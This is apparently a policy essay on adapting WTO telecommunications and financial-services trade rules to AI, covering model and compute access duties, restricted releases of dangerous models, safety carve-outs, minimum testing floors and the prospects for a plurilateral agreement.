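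If the outside auditors promised in the United States acted as regulators, they would not meet the principle that a regulator must not be accountable to any supplier. In September 2026 AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December. A company that hires and pays its auditor can usually replace it, so the auditor is accountable to the company. That arrangement is tolerable while auditors only advise. If a government began to treat a clean audit as permission to release a model, it should choose the auditor itself and pay for the work through a levy on all developers.

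The 2026 version of the telecommunications principles added a ban on regulators' financial interests, which would be worth keeping for AI. The American government receives a share of revenue from certain chip sales to China. Although this is not a shareholding, a government that earns money by granting a licence is hardly neutral in deciding whether to grant it.

USTA, the lobby for America's local telephone companies, also wanted regulators to be independent of "short-term political considerations". That would be a useful addition for AI, because ministers may want to rush a national champion's model to market or delay a foreign one during a trade dispute, for reasons unrelated to safety.

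### What a dominant AI company could do to its competitors

The competitive safeguards mostly need new examples. Suppose a start-up builds a legal assistant on a large developer's model. Every question from the start-up's customers passes through the developer's machines, so the developer could learn which features sell and then build its own assistant. An incumbent telephone company could use an entrant's traffic forecasts in much the same way. The developer could also change its interface without warning, so that the start-up's product stops working. Cross-subsidy is harder to judge, because a developer may sell below cost today only because it expects its computing costs to fall.

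A developer could also give competitors a worse service at the same price. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells access to its model while competing with the applications built on it. The developer can make those applications slower or less reliable, which pays when:

α × m × s₁ × [(1 − s₁) + s₂] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the developer gains by drawing customers to its own application. This gain depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model (α), the developer's profit margin on its application (m), its market share (s₁) and each competitor's share (s₂). The right side is the income the developer loses as competitors stop buying access. This loss depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a competitor enters the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to the quality of access (η), and that quality (q).

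So a developer has most reason to discriminate when its own application is profitable and its competitors have nowhere else to go. This account of the incentive is sensible, but Besanson's figures for particular companies are doubtful. The formula cannot produce a quality gap above 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the inputs given for Google, yet Besanson reports a gap of 0.27. Besanson offers these figures only as rough comparisons and says nobody has systematically measured the real gaps.

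### A model works without being connected to anyone

The interconnection principle carries over badly to AI. A telephone company with a thousand customers can offer them very little until they can call everyone else, but an AI model can answer a user's questions just as well whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Frontier models do not form a network in this sense, so they differ from the other network industries for which *Competition regimes in telecommunications and the international trading system* suggested the Reference Paper as a possible template.

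Some AI products do need links to other software. An assistant on a phone is much more useful if it can open other apps, and software agents may need to deal with agents from other companies. But on a phone, the bottleneck is the operating system, and the company that controls it may not have the best model.

What most competitors want from a large AI company is an input for their own products. A government could impose three quite different duties to provide one:

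| Duty on the supplier | What the customer receives | Can the supplier stop misuse later? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent out compute | Time on the supplier's machines | Yes, by ending the rental |
| Sell the use of a model | Answers through an interface | Yes, by closing the account |
| Hand over weights | A copy of the model | No |

Applying the telecommunications wording to model weights would be reckless. The Reference Paper requires interconnection at any technically feasible point, and copying a file is almost always technically feasible. A developer that had to hand over its weights could not get them back if the customer turned out to be careless or hostile. An AI version should therefore leave out any duty to share weights.

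A duty to sell the use of a model is less dangerous, but "cost-oriented" rates would be difficult to set. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, and processing a batch of text costs $2 in computing, for which the developer charges $10. A rate covering only the computing would be $2 and would recover none of the training cost. If the developer expects to sell 250 million batches before the model becomes obsolete, training adds $4 to each and the rate becomes $6. But if a better model appears early and the developer sells only 125 million, it has to charge the full $10 to break even. The regulator would have to predict how long the model would sell, which even the developer can't do with much confidence.

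The rule on unbundled access in the 2026 Agreement on Electronic Commerce is a better template for AI because it does not require cost-oriented prices. A regulator could then check that competitors pay the same price as other customers without working out what that price should be.

Compute is the easiest of the three to treat as a utility, since one hour on a given chip is much like another. But if a data centre is full, a provider with a duty to serve a competitor would have to turn another customer away.

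### Is anything in AI an essential facility?

An essential facility has few suppliers and no feasible substitute. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and finds the first two highly concentrated. Nvidia designed the chips behind ChatGPT, for example, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them. But chips are goods, so a text attached to services schedules would cover renting computing time on them but not selling them.

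Cloud computing comes closer. Narechania and Sitaraman name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the dominant companies. On 8 December 2026 the European Union designated the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft under its Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on large platforms called gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* describes them as the largest cloud providers in the EU, with a leading position held for nearly two decades. Their proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave, and their investments in AI reinforce this. Both companies have six months to comply, and Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks* reports that the Commission is still considering further rules.

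These findings would help to show that the two companies are major suppliers. They do not quite show that either controls an essential facility, because customers may still be able to replace a cloud provider that is hard to leave. Other companies rent out compute, and the largest AI developers can build their own data centres.

A shortage can also look like market power. According to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. A company in that position badly needs more compute, but if every provider is full, none is withholding it, and an access duty would only change who gets the existing chips.

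For models, the best evidence is how quickly competitors can get a substitute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best models with downloadable weights to the first publicly available closed model with the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

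Kimi K3.1 Pro also launched at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Governments would have had little need for the Reference Paper if entrants in the 1990s could have easily obtained a copy of the incumbent's telephone network that was only three months out of date.

So closed models as a group don't look like essential facilities. But Narechania and Sitaraman warn against relying too much on open models. Somebody still has to run them, often on a cloud owned by a company with a competing model, and large companies can use free software to strengthen their own platforms. The supply of open models is also uncertain, because Moonshot could stop publishing its weights or China could make it stop.

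The average lag can also hide a much larger gap in one skill. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison therefore omits any model that its developer withholds from the public, although that may be the model competitors most want to use.

### The case for access duties, and the replies

Utility law offers the oldest argument for access duties. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that anyone shut out of foundation models may suffer a serious economic disadvantage, like a business without electricity. American law has long barred electric utilities from giving customers undue preference, and a 2002 European directive let telecommunications regulators order access to networks. Competition law has a similar principle, the essential facilities doctrine. *ICANN and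 Antitrust*, an article about control of internet addresses, explains that the owner of such a facility may have to share it with competitors on reasonable terms.

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before the largest companies become entrenched, because antitrust cases tend to come too late. They suggest that cloud providers publish uniform prices and serve all customers, and that similar rules could apply to models. They also propose a common interface for models, so that an application could switch suppliers as easily as a telephone customer changes carriers while keeping the same number.

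Narechania and Sitaraman prefer a stricter remedy, which would keep cloud companies out of the businesses that depend on the cloud. The precedent is a 1906 American law that stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. They think such a ban is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator can see whether a company is in a forbidden business but may struggle to notice that it serves a competitor slightly worse. They may well be right, but a trade agreement is a poor place for this remedy. The Reference Paper never required governments to break up their telephone companies, and few governments would have signed it if it had.

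The usual reply is that companies invest less when they must share the results. Besanson accepts part of this and would let providers keep some advantage for their own products. The market is also already quite competitive. By Besanson's figures for April 2026, Anthropic had 32 per cent of the market for models sold to businesses through an interface, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent. Unlike Telmex's competitors in Mexico, these companies are legally free to undercut each other.

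*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an earlier policy paper by Besanson and Celani, notes that American courts are reluctant to impose broad access duties in advance. It proposes duties only for companies that evidence shows to be gatekeepers. Auditors would send identical requests through different channels and compare the results, without requiring the company to reveal its weights. This seems more workable than open access for everyone, and it would fit the idea of a major supplier quite well.

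Europe has gone further than these proposals in one respect, by ordering Google in July 2026 to give competing AI assistants the same access to Android phones as Google's own assistant, Gemini. By July 2027, users should be able to wake another assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another company's app, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google must provide this access free of charge, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

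Google replied that such deep access would bypass safety protections and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but an assistant that can act inside a banking app could do real damage. The final order therefore lets Google run a certification scheme for five sensitive features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this gives discretion back to Google, even though Google's discretion was the problem.

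Google must also share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. It may first assess whether a recipient poses serious security risks. So Europe has accepted that a duty to give access needs a security check, but it has left the check largely to Google, when an independent regulator would be a better judge.

The case for access is strongest for operating systems and the cloud, where customers find it hard to switch providers. It is weaker for the use of models, because there are several good suppliers.

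### A hacking model for vetted customers only

Some models may be too dangerous to offer to everybody. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws. By Besanson's count, the programme, called Project Glasswing, had about a dozen partners, while Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. Limiting access has a clear safety rationale, because the same skills would help an attacker find flaws first.

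Suppose an American developer does the same after the United States has attached an AI version of the Reference Paper to its schedule, with the original wording changed as little as possible. A Brazilian company tests the computer systems of American banks over the internet. The developer's partners include one of the company's competitors, but the developer turns the company away, and Brazil brings a WTO case.

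Brazil would first have to show that the developer is a major supplier. It would define the market as narrowly as it could, perhaps as models able to find this kind of flaw. The panel in the Mexican case accepted a similarly narrow market. Brazil would have a good argument if no other model could find such flaws, even if many could do ordinary tasks such as writing e-mails.

Its strongest textual support would then come from the interconnection principle. Under the WTO text, a major supplier must offer interconnection on non-discriminatory terms and of a quality no less favourable than it provides "for like services of non-affiliated service suppliers". The partner and the Brazilian company sell the same kind of test, so the partner's access becomes the standard for comparison. Keeping the model in-house might not help the developer, because the clause also covers the supplier's "own like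 services". A developer that used the model to sell its own security tests could face the same demand.

The Brazilian company could also argue that access must come "in a timely fashion", so a promise to release the model once it is safer might not be enough. It could also cite the competitive safeguards, which forbid a major supplier to withhold technical information about essential facilities that others need to provide their services. That clause is less useful, since a company can receive information about a model without being allowed to use it.

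The developer could fairly reply that non-discriminatory terms need not mean access for everyone, since it could vet all applicants the same way and reject those who fail. But this defence requires a real test, and a developer that invited its partners privately might not have one. Presumably nobody in 1996 worried that a new carrier would use its link to attack a bank, so the interconnection rules don't mention misuse.

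By the panel's reasoning in the Mexican ruling, the Brazilian company is supplying tests into the United States, even if it buys part of the service from the developer. The United States could therefore owe the company fair access even if the company had no office there. Without the ruling, the United States could answer that the developer was exporting the use of its model and that American commitments did not cover exports. A company that tested only Brazilian banks could not rely on the ruling, because it would be supplying nothing to the American market.

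The United States would also have to defend the developer's own decision to withhold the model, so there might be no law, official test or published level of acceptable risk to show a panel. The complaint would be that the government had failed to order access, so a developer acting responsibly could put its government in breach of a treaty.

Besanson proposes three conditions for treating a restricted release as a genuine safety measure. The developer must publish its reasons, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set out the technical conditions for a wider release, with regular reviews. In Besanson's view, Project Glasswing met these conditions in April 2026, partly because its partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

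The inclusion of competitors suggests that Anthropic wasn't simply protecting its business, but it doesn't show that everyone with a comparable need got access. Hospitals, power companies and foreign banks also have software to protect, and a dozen partners can't include them all. Need is also an incomplete test, because a hospital may need the model badly but have such poor security that criminals would soon be using it. A better test would be whether an applicant has a defensive purpose and can keep the model secure, regardless of nationality.

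The Reference Paper provides for an independent domestic body to handle disputes between carriers, which would be worth copying for AI. If a similar body could review AI developers' refusals and see confidential evidence, the Brazilian company could get an answer from people who understood the risk, long before a trade panel had to consider the dispute.

### Public access and scarce compute

The universal service principle transfers easily to AI because it permits governments to act without requiring anything of them. A government might give every school a free allowance of model use and pay for it by charging all developers a levy proportional to their revenue.

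Universal AI service would have different costs from universal telephone service. Connecting a remote village is expensive mainly because of the line. Once the village has internet access, serving a model there costs about the same as in the capital, but each additional question uses computing power. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes public AI utilities that budget computing power and decide which uses have priority. Universal AI service is therefore partly a question of allocation, which the sixth principle also covers.

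The most important scarce resource in telecommunications is radio spectrum. Governments have to allocate it because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Compute doesn't have this problem, and companies can make more of it, so most of it will probably stay in private hands. But governments control some of it. The National AI Research Resource, an American plan discussed by Narechania and Sitaraman, would give researchers computing power and data, and Japan planned a public supercomputer for AI companies.

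If a government had 10,000 processors and received requests for 40,000, the sixth principle would allow it to hold an auction, draw lots or judge proposals, provided it published the rules and followed them. It could reserve a quarter of the processors for safety research if it defined that research clearly. It could not secretly give them to a company with connections in the ministry. The original exception for frequencies in government use would also work well for AI, since few governments would reveal in detail how much compute their armed forces have.

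The word "non-discriminatory" would cause more trouble. Governments often build public compute to help their own researchers and start-ups, but the telecommunications wording would give foreign applicants a strong claim to equal treatment. Many governments would probably refuse to sign on those terms. They might accept a narrower rule that required fair treatment among eligible applicants and let each government define eligibility in its schedule.

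## Could a clause protecting safety rules resolve the conflict?

The country that refused a licence to the foreign developer's virus-capable model could probably defend itself under the general exceptions, but it might still lose if a milder safeguard would have worked or if it had forgotten about an exemption for domestic developers. A clause written for AI safety rules could reduce both risks. Trade treaties already contain similar clauses for other kinds of regulation, including financial regulation.

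### The clause for banks

Prudential regulation is meant to stop banks and insurers from failing and losing their customers' money. The GATS Annex on Financial Services protects such regulation with a two-sentence clause known as the prudential carve-out. Under the first sentence, a member "shall not be prevented from taking measures for prudential reasons", whatever else the GATS provides. These reasons include protecting depositors, investors and policy holders, and keeping the financial system stable. Under the second, a member may not use a measure that breaks GATS rules "as a means of avoiding" its commitments or other duties under the treaty.

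Suppose a country has promised to let foreign banks in, then turns one away because it holds too little capital. The clause's first sentence should protect that decision. But if the country turns away every foreign bank on this ground while weaker local banks stay open, the second sentence should prohibit it.

The carve-out is easier to satisfy than the general exceptions because a measure need only be "for" prudential reasons. The United States argued in a WTO dispute (USTR, *Argentina*) that this wording does not require a panel to ask whether the measure is "necessary" or the least restrictive available.

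The carve-out covers only measures affecting financial services. A rule against letting a model approve loans without human review would probably qualify, but a licence for general-purpose models would not.

### Does the second sentence undo the first?

After the 2008 financial crisis, Pascal Lamy, then the WTO's Director-General, cited the carve-out as proof that trade rules left governments free to regulate banks. Public Citizen (2009) replied that Lamy had quoted only its first sentence, and that the second "largely cancels out" the protection. A government normally files a complaint only when it thinks another government's measure breaks the rules. If breaking the rules counts as avoiding them, the carve-out fails in the cases where the regulating government needs it.

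Barbee and Lester (2014), in *Financial Services in the TTIP*, call this reading a stretch. They think the second sentence works like the opening clause of the general exceptions, by ruling out measures whose stated purpose is a pretext. As US Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner similarly described the same wording in American trade agreements as a safeguard against protectionism. *The Scope of the Prudential Exception* (2014) records that the United States also took this view of the GATS clause at the WTO.

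Their reading is better, because Public Citizen's would leave the first sentence with no effect. But the clause is poorly drafted. Its second sentence repeats that the measure breaks the rules, which the first sentence already allows for, and does not explain what "avoiding" a commitment means.

In 1991, Canada, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a clearer draft, which protected "reasonable measures taken for prudential reasons" unless a government applied them as an arbitrary or unjustifiable restriction or form of discrimination. This wording would not obviously give regulators more freedom, since a panel would have to decide what was reasonable. Barbee and Lester propose keeping the carve-out's first sentence and replacing the second with a ban on arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail.

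Governments have been reluctant to revisit the existing wording. When Ecuador asked WTO members to review it in 2011, the European Union warned that interpreting the carve-out might narrow it. A US Treasury official worried that better wording in new treaties would imply that the old wording didn't work. ASEAN's *Annex on Financial Services* (2021) repeats both sentences and adds measures to stabilise the exchange rate. The 2026 Agreement on Electronic Commerce also adopts the GATS clause. Bot Populi, a digital policy website, had objected to a similar provision in an earlier draft and wanted a more explicit carve-out, partly because of AI's growing use in finance.

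### Why Argentina could not use it

Argentina was the first government to invoke the carve-out in a WTO dispute, in a case that Panama brought over Argentine measures against tax evasion. Argentina classed countries as "cooperative" or "non-cooperative" according to whether they exchanged tax information with it. It imposed extra conditions on reinsurers and stock-market orders from non-cooperative countries entering the Argentine market. Argentina defended both measures as prudential.

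The panel was lenient about aims in its 2015 report. It accepted that Argentina wanted to protect policy holders, keep insurers solvent and prevent money laundering. Hope's *The prudential carve-out* says the panel also held that the danger need not be imminent and that the measure need not follow an international standard. Both points would matter for AI, because governments want to act before harm occurs and have few agreed standards to follow.

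Argentina lost because the panel took the word "for" to require "a rational relationship of cause and effect" between the measure and its aim, and Argentina's list of cooperative countries had no such relationship. A country could get onto the list just by opening talks. *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* (Delimatsis and Hoekman, 2018) reports that Panama moved onto it in January 2014, although Panama had no agreement to exchange information and denied having asked for talks. So Argentina was admitting companies from some countries that gave it no information while restricting companies from others.

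The panel therefore never had to interpret the second sentence, and neither side appealed the panel's reading of "for". Panama did appeal on another point, arguing that the carve-out could not excuse limits on market access. The Appellate Body's report, the WTO's *Argentina* (2016), rejected this and confirmed that the carve-out can excuse a breach of any GATS obligation. It also reversed the discrimination finding that Argentina had needed the carve-out to excuse, because the panel had not properly established that the services were "like", so Argentina was left with no violation even though its prudential defence had failed.

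Hope expected the ruling to relieve financial regulators. Tucker (2015) was less impressed, arguing in *WTaxO Lesson #1* that the panel's test was in some ways harsher than the test for the general exceptions, because a single inconsistency could defeat the whole measure. Both have a point, since the panel let Argentina choose its aims and did not ask whether a milder measure would do, but expected it to apply its own reasoning consistently. The same test would be sensible for an AI safety rule.

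### Three other designs

Under Article 25 of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, in the text published by the WTO, nothing in the agreement prevents a party from protecting personal data, including by restricting transfers abroad, provided that its law offers some way to make transfers "under conditions of general application". These are objective conditions that apply to an open-ended group of companies. A country may therefore require companies to sign a standard contract before sending data abroad, but it can't rely on Article 25 if it leaves them no lawful way to send any. The article has no necessity test, so a panel only has to check whether the law offers a way to make transfers under such conditions.

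An AI version could protect any licensing law that gave every developer a route to approval on published, objective conditions. But Article 25 offers limited protection because the agreement's exceptions do not reduce the parties' obligations under other WTO treaties. A privacy law that breaches the GATS therefore still needs a defence under the GATS. An AI safety clause in a separate agreement could have the same limitation. To protect the licensing country fully, negotiators would have to add the clause to the GATS or write it into the country's schedule.

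Alternatively, the clause could let each member define its own aim, as the Reference Paper does for universal service. A country would decide how much added risk of an engineered epidemic to accept, and a panel would examine only whether the licence was more burdensome than that level of protection required. This would change little, since WTO case law already lets governments choose their level of health protection. It would mainly help with dangers that are harder to classify as health risks, such as a model that evades human control.

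The third approach relies on international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already gives some protection to rules that follow them. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) goes further. If a measure conforms to an international standard, a panel must treat it as necessary to protect health and presume it lawful. A government may set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification.

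The SPS Agreement also lets a government act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A similar rule would suit AI well, because a country could refuse a model based on early laboratory studies as long as it kept testing and reconsidered the refusal when the results came in.

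### Who would write the AI standard?

A presumption of this kind gives power to whoever writes the standard. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, approved limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Communities, which banned beef from cattle treated with these hormones, lost a WTO case in 1998 because they had kept the ban without an adequate risk assessment. The Codex limits were voluntary and had passed narrowly, but they still became a reason to require proof from a government that wanted stricter rules.

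AI has no equivalent of Codex. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint committee on AI and published a standard in 2023 on how organisations should manage AI systems. The standard sets no limit on how much help an AI system may give with a virus. ISO standards often take about three years to write, and much of the expertise on frontier models belongs to the companies that the standard would restrain.

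Government safety institutes would be better placed to design the tests. But the network that several of them formed in 2024 began without China, and the GATS gives weight only to standards from bodies open to all WTO members. A panel would therefore have no duty to consider a test written by a small group of institutes, even if the test were excellent.

Anti-money-laundering rules offer a possible compromise. The Financial Action Task Force sets the standards, and its members review one another's compliance. It had 37 members when Delimatsis and Hoekman wrote, but more than 180 countries had endorsed its recommendations. For AI, a similar group of technically capable governments could draft the tests, and a body open to every WTO member could then adopt them. Adoption would be slow and political, but without it countries outside the group would have little reason to accept the tests.

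A common standard would also save developers from preparing for a different test in every country. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) warns that diverging AI regulation could particularly hurt the trade opportunities of smaller businesses.

### Requiring safety rules instead of only allowing them

All these clauses leave governments free not to regulate. If one country tests frontier models and its neighbour doesn't, a developer can release an untested model from the neighbour, and a virus made using that model would spread across the border.

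A trade agreement could instead require every member to have safety rules. The Reference Paper requires governments to maintain competition rules for telecommunications. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires them to make patents available in all fields of technology, with terms of at least 20 years from the date of application. India, which had not allowed patents on medicines themselves, had to introduce them in 2005. An AI clause might read: "Each member shall require developers to test frontier models for the listed dangers before release, and shall prevent the release of any model that fails."

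Binding rules on frontier AI would set a floor, the least regulation a member must have. Most trade rules that affect regulation work as a ceiling, because they limit how far a government may restrict trade. If the floor required testing whether models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, a country that tested only for biological weapons would breach it. A country could go above the floor by also testing whether a model resists being shut down, but it might have to show that the extra test is no more burdensome than necessary.

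A clause requiring minimum safety measures would not by itself remove the agreement's limits on regulation. A government could be obliged to run a test and then face a complaint that the test restricted trade. The agreement should therefore treat any measure the clause requires as necessary, as the SPS Agreement does for measures that conform to international standards.

A floor would also address one of the hardest objections to the refused licence, that attackers could use an equally dangerous model from another country. If that country had accepted the floor, it would have to test the model too, so each refusal would do more good.

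Enforcing a minimum safety standard would need its own remedy. WTO retaliation normally matches the value of the trade the complaining country has lost, but a country endangered by its neighbour's untested model may have lost no trade. A better remedy would let the country block its neighbour's models until the neighbour began testing them.

### The refused licence under each design

In the table below, the licensing country tested the foreign model properly and treated domestic models the same way. The AI clauses are hypothetical and would apply to the GATS itself.

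| Design | What the country has to show | Does the refusal stand? |
|---|---|---|
| General exceptions, as now | No milder measure would do, and no unjustified discrimination | Probably |
| Clause like the prudential carve-out | A rational link between the refusal and the danger | Yes |
| Clause like Article 25 | A law with a general route to approval | Yes |
| Right to define the aim | No less burdensome way to reach the chosen level of protection | Probably |
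| Presumption for international standards | The refusal follows a recognised standard | Yes, if a suitable standard exists |
| Floor with a linking rule | The treaty required the refusal | Yes |

The designs differ more when the facts favour the country less. Suppose the developer had offered to sell the model only to vetted hospitals, and the office refused without considering the offer. Under the general exceptions or the right to define the aim, the country could well lose, because it may have ignored a milder measure that would have worked. Under a clause like the prudential carve-out, it should still win, because keeping a dangerous model off the market is rationally linked to preventing its misuse. The floor would protect the refusal only if selling to vetted hospitals counted as a release.

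Suppose that the office did consider the offer, but one of the two domestic models it licensed had failed the same virus test. The country should lose under a clause like the prudential carve-out, for much the same reason as Argentina did. A serious weakness of a clause copied closely from Article 25 is that the country might still win, because Article 25 concerns what the law provides and not how officials apply it. Under a floor, the country would be right to refuse the foreign model but in breach for licensing the domestic one, and would have to withdraw that licence.

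The best permissive clause would probably combine the first sentence of the prudential carve-out with Barbee and Lester's ban on unjustifiable discrimination. It would let a cautious government refuse more models than other governments would, as long as it applied the same caution to domestic models.

### Objections

A trade panel would still have to judge technical risk, and the Mexican telephone case gives little reason to trust it to do so. The financial annex offers a partial solution. According to Trujillo, in *Demystifying the Prudential Carve-out*, the annex requires an expert panel for prudential disputes, and that panel should test only whether the measure is a reasonable means to its end. An AI clause could copy both features. The panel would then check that the office's tests measured something relevant to an epidemic and that the office had acted on the results, without having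 to calculate the probability of an epidemic. Independent experts would be harder to find than in finance, because so many specialists in frontier models work for the developers.

Governments may also hesitate to regulate if they expect a complaint. Public Citizen points out that the prudential carve-out gives a government a defence against a complaint but doesn't prevent one. Cornford (2016) reports in *Coverage of prudential measures in the GATS* that Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, worried that putting limits on prudential rules into trade agreements would lead to decisions based on commercial advantage.

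The record in finance is fairly reassuring, since about two decades passed before anyone invoked the carve-out in a dispute. Hope suggests that financial regulators know one another well and don't much want their peers' rules challenged. AI regulators are newer and may not show the same restraint. The lack of disputes also doesn't show how many rules governments dropped because they feared one. An AI clause could reduce that fear by requiring the complaining government to prove abuse. In the Argentine case, the government defending its measures bore the burden of proof.

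The opposite worry is that governments will use "safety" as an excuse for protectionism. A ban on discrimination would prohibit crude cases, such as a test that only foreign models must pass. It would be less effective against a test that officials quietly designed around a domestic model's strengths. The definition of safety matters even more. The Argentine panel read "prudential" broadly, and a panel that read "safety" the same way might accept rules against job losses or unwelcome political opinions. The clause should therefore list the harms it covers, such as mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure, even though the list will omit dangers nobody has foreseen.

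The last objection is that a treaty's minimum may become the norm. Once a treaty requires two tests, developers will argue that two are enough, and ministers may find it convenient to agree. This could happen, but treaty minimums don't always have that effect. Many countries protect their telecommunications regulators far better than the Reference Paper calls for, and later trade agreements have required stronger patent protection than TRIPS does.

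An outdated minimum standard may be the greater danger. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce provides for a first review within two years of taking effect, which would be far too slow for tests of frontier models. An AI treaty should set the duty to test and the list of dangers in its text, and let a technical body revise the tests whenever developers learn to pass them without making their models safer.

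## Could such an instrument be adopted and enforced today?

Governments could write AI principles into their own GATS schedules, persuade all WTO members to add an agreement to WTO rules, or sign an agreement among themselves and seek the WTO's approval later. Groups of members have tried each approach since 2021, though never for AI.

### Writing principles into schedules

In December 2021, 67 WTO members, including the United States, the European Union and China, concluded the Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation, which sets common rules for how governments license service suppliers and set qualifications and technical standards. As with the telecommunications text, a government accepts the paper by attaching it to its schedule under Article XVIII, and must then meet the paper's obligations toward every WTO member.

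The WTO's 2021 Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation applies in sectors that a government has opened to foreign suppliers. It requires a licensing office to publish its requirements, indicate where practicable how long a decision will take, give rejected applicants its reasons and decide independently of the suppliers it licenses. Negotiators left out a general test of whether licensing requirements are necessary. If a government has accepted the 2021 paper and made a commitment on computer services that covers AI models, its licensing office already has most of the duties that an AI version of the Telecommunications Reference Paper's licensing principle would impose.

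A member adds a commitment by circulating a revised schedule, which takes effect after 45 days unless another member objects. India and South Africa have objected to such revisions. They had argued in 2021 that a group of members could not use their schedules to bring new rules into the WTO, because the founding treaty has its own amendment procedure and under the GATS a council of all members is meant to develop rules on licensing. Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand legal scholar, called such negotiations illegitimate. Critics treat the telecommunications talks differently because ministers from the whole membership authorised them in 1994.

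The participants had the better legal argument. Article XVIII expressly allows such commitments and doesn't require anyone's permission, and a government that makes extra commitments to every member takes nothing away from members that make none. The objections still delayed the text by about a year. India and South Africa had dropped them by February 2024, when the first commitments took effect and 72 members were taking part.

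This method works for adding duties, such as a duty to test frontier models, but works badly for a clause protecting safety rules. If the clause let a government break an existing market access commitment, its trading partners would have less than before, and the government would have to compensate them. A government making a new commitment could avoid this by including the protection from the start.

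### One government can block a new WTO agreement

Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty is for plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that accept them. Adding one requires a consensus of all 166 members. Supporters of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce asked to add it in February and December 2025 and failed both times.

Wide support does not guarantee that the WTO will adopt an agreement. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) reports that 131 members back an agreement to make foreign investment easier, but that all twelve attempts to add it to the WTO's rules have failed, at least once because of India alone. India argues that agreements among some members undermine a system meant for all, and that subjects such as investment are outside the WTO's mandate.

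India could raise both objections to an AI safety agreement. The objection about the mandate would be harder to answer than it was for investment, because preventing an engineered epidemic is further from the WTO's usual work. A text on fair access to compute would seem closer to that work.

Some other countries have objections similar to India's. In October 2026 the 64-member group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries argued that plurilateral talks must stay within the WTO's mandate and are not a fallback when consensus fails. Forty of those countries support the blocked investment agreement, so their objections may be negotiable. The European Union has proposed ways to ease decision-making by consensus. However, the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, ended its October meeting without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO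 General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### Going ahead without consensus

The WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, showed how hard it is for the full membership to agree. Members had promised for 28 years not to charge customs duties on electronic commerce, but Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension of that promise. Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026) reports that 23 governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, then made the same promise to one another.

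On 28 March, during the conference, 66 supporters of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce adopted interim arrangements that let it take effect among the governments that accept it. The supporters are still asking the WTO to add the agreement to Annex 4. They account for about 70 per cent of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint release from Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks. Later official counts give 67 members, perhaps because the European Union is a WTO member alongside its 27 member states.

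The agreement is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances, and a footnote in the WTO text counts the European Union's as 27, so the European Union and 18 others would be enough. Without the European Union, the group has only 39 governments, or 40 with Chile, which said in June that it would join. Unless several more join, the agreement cannot enter into force until the European Union accepts it.

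Bringing the E-Commerce Agreement into force will take time. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), dated 13 July, the European Commission asks EU governments to approve the agreement, but they first need the European Parliament's consent. Switzerland is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026). The WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027* quotes Singapore's ambassador calling the mid-2027 date "ambitious but feasible". By June, 73 members supported the agreement's text, including several that had not joined the interim arrangements.

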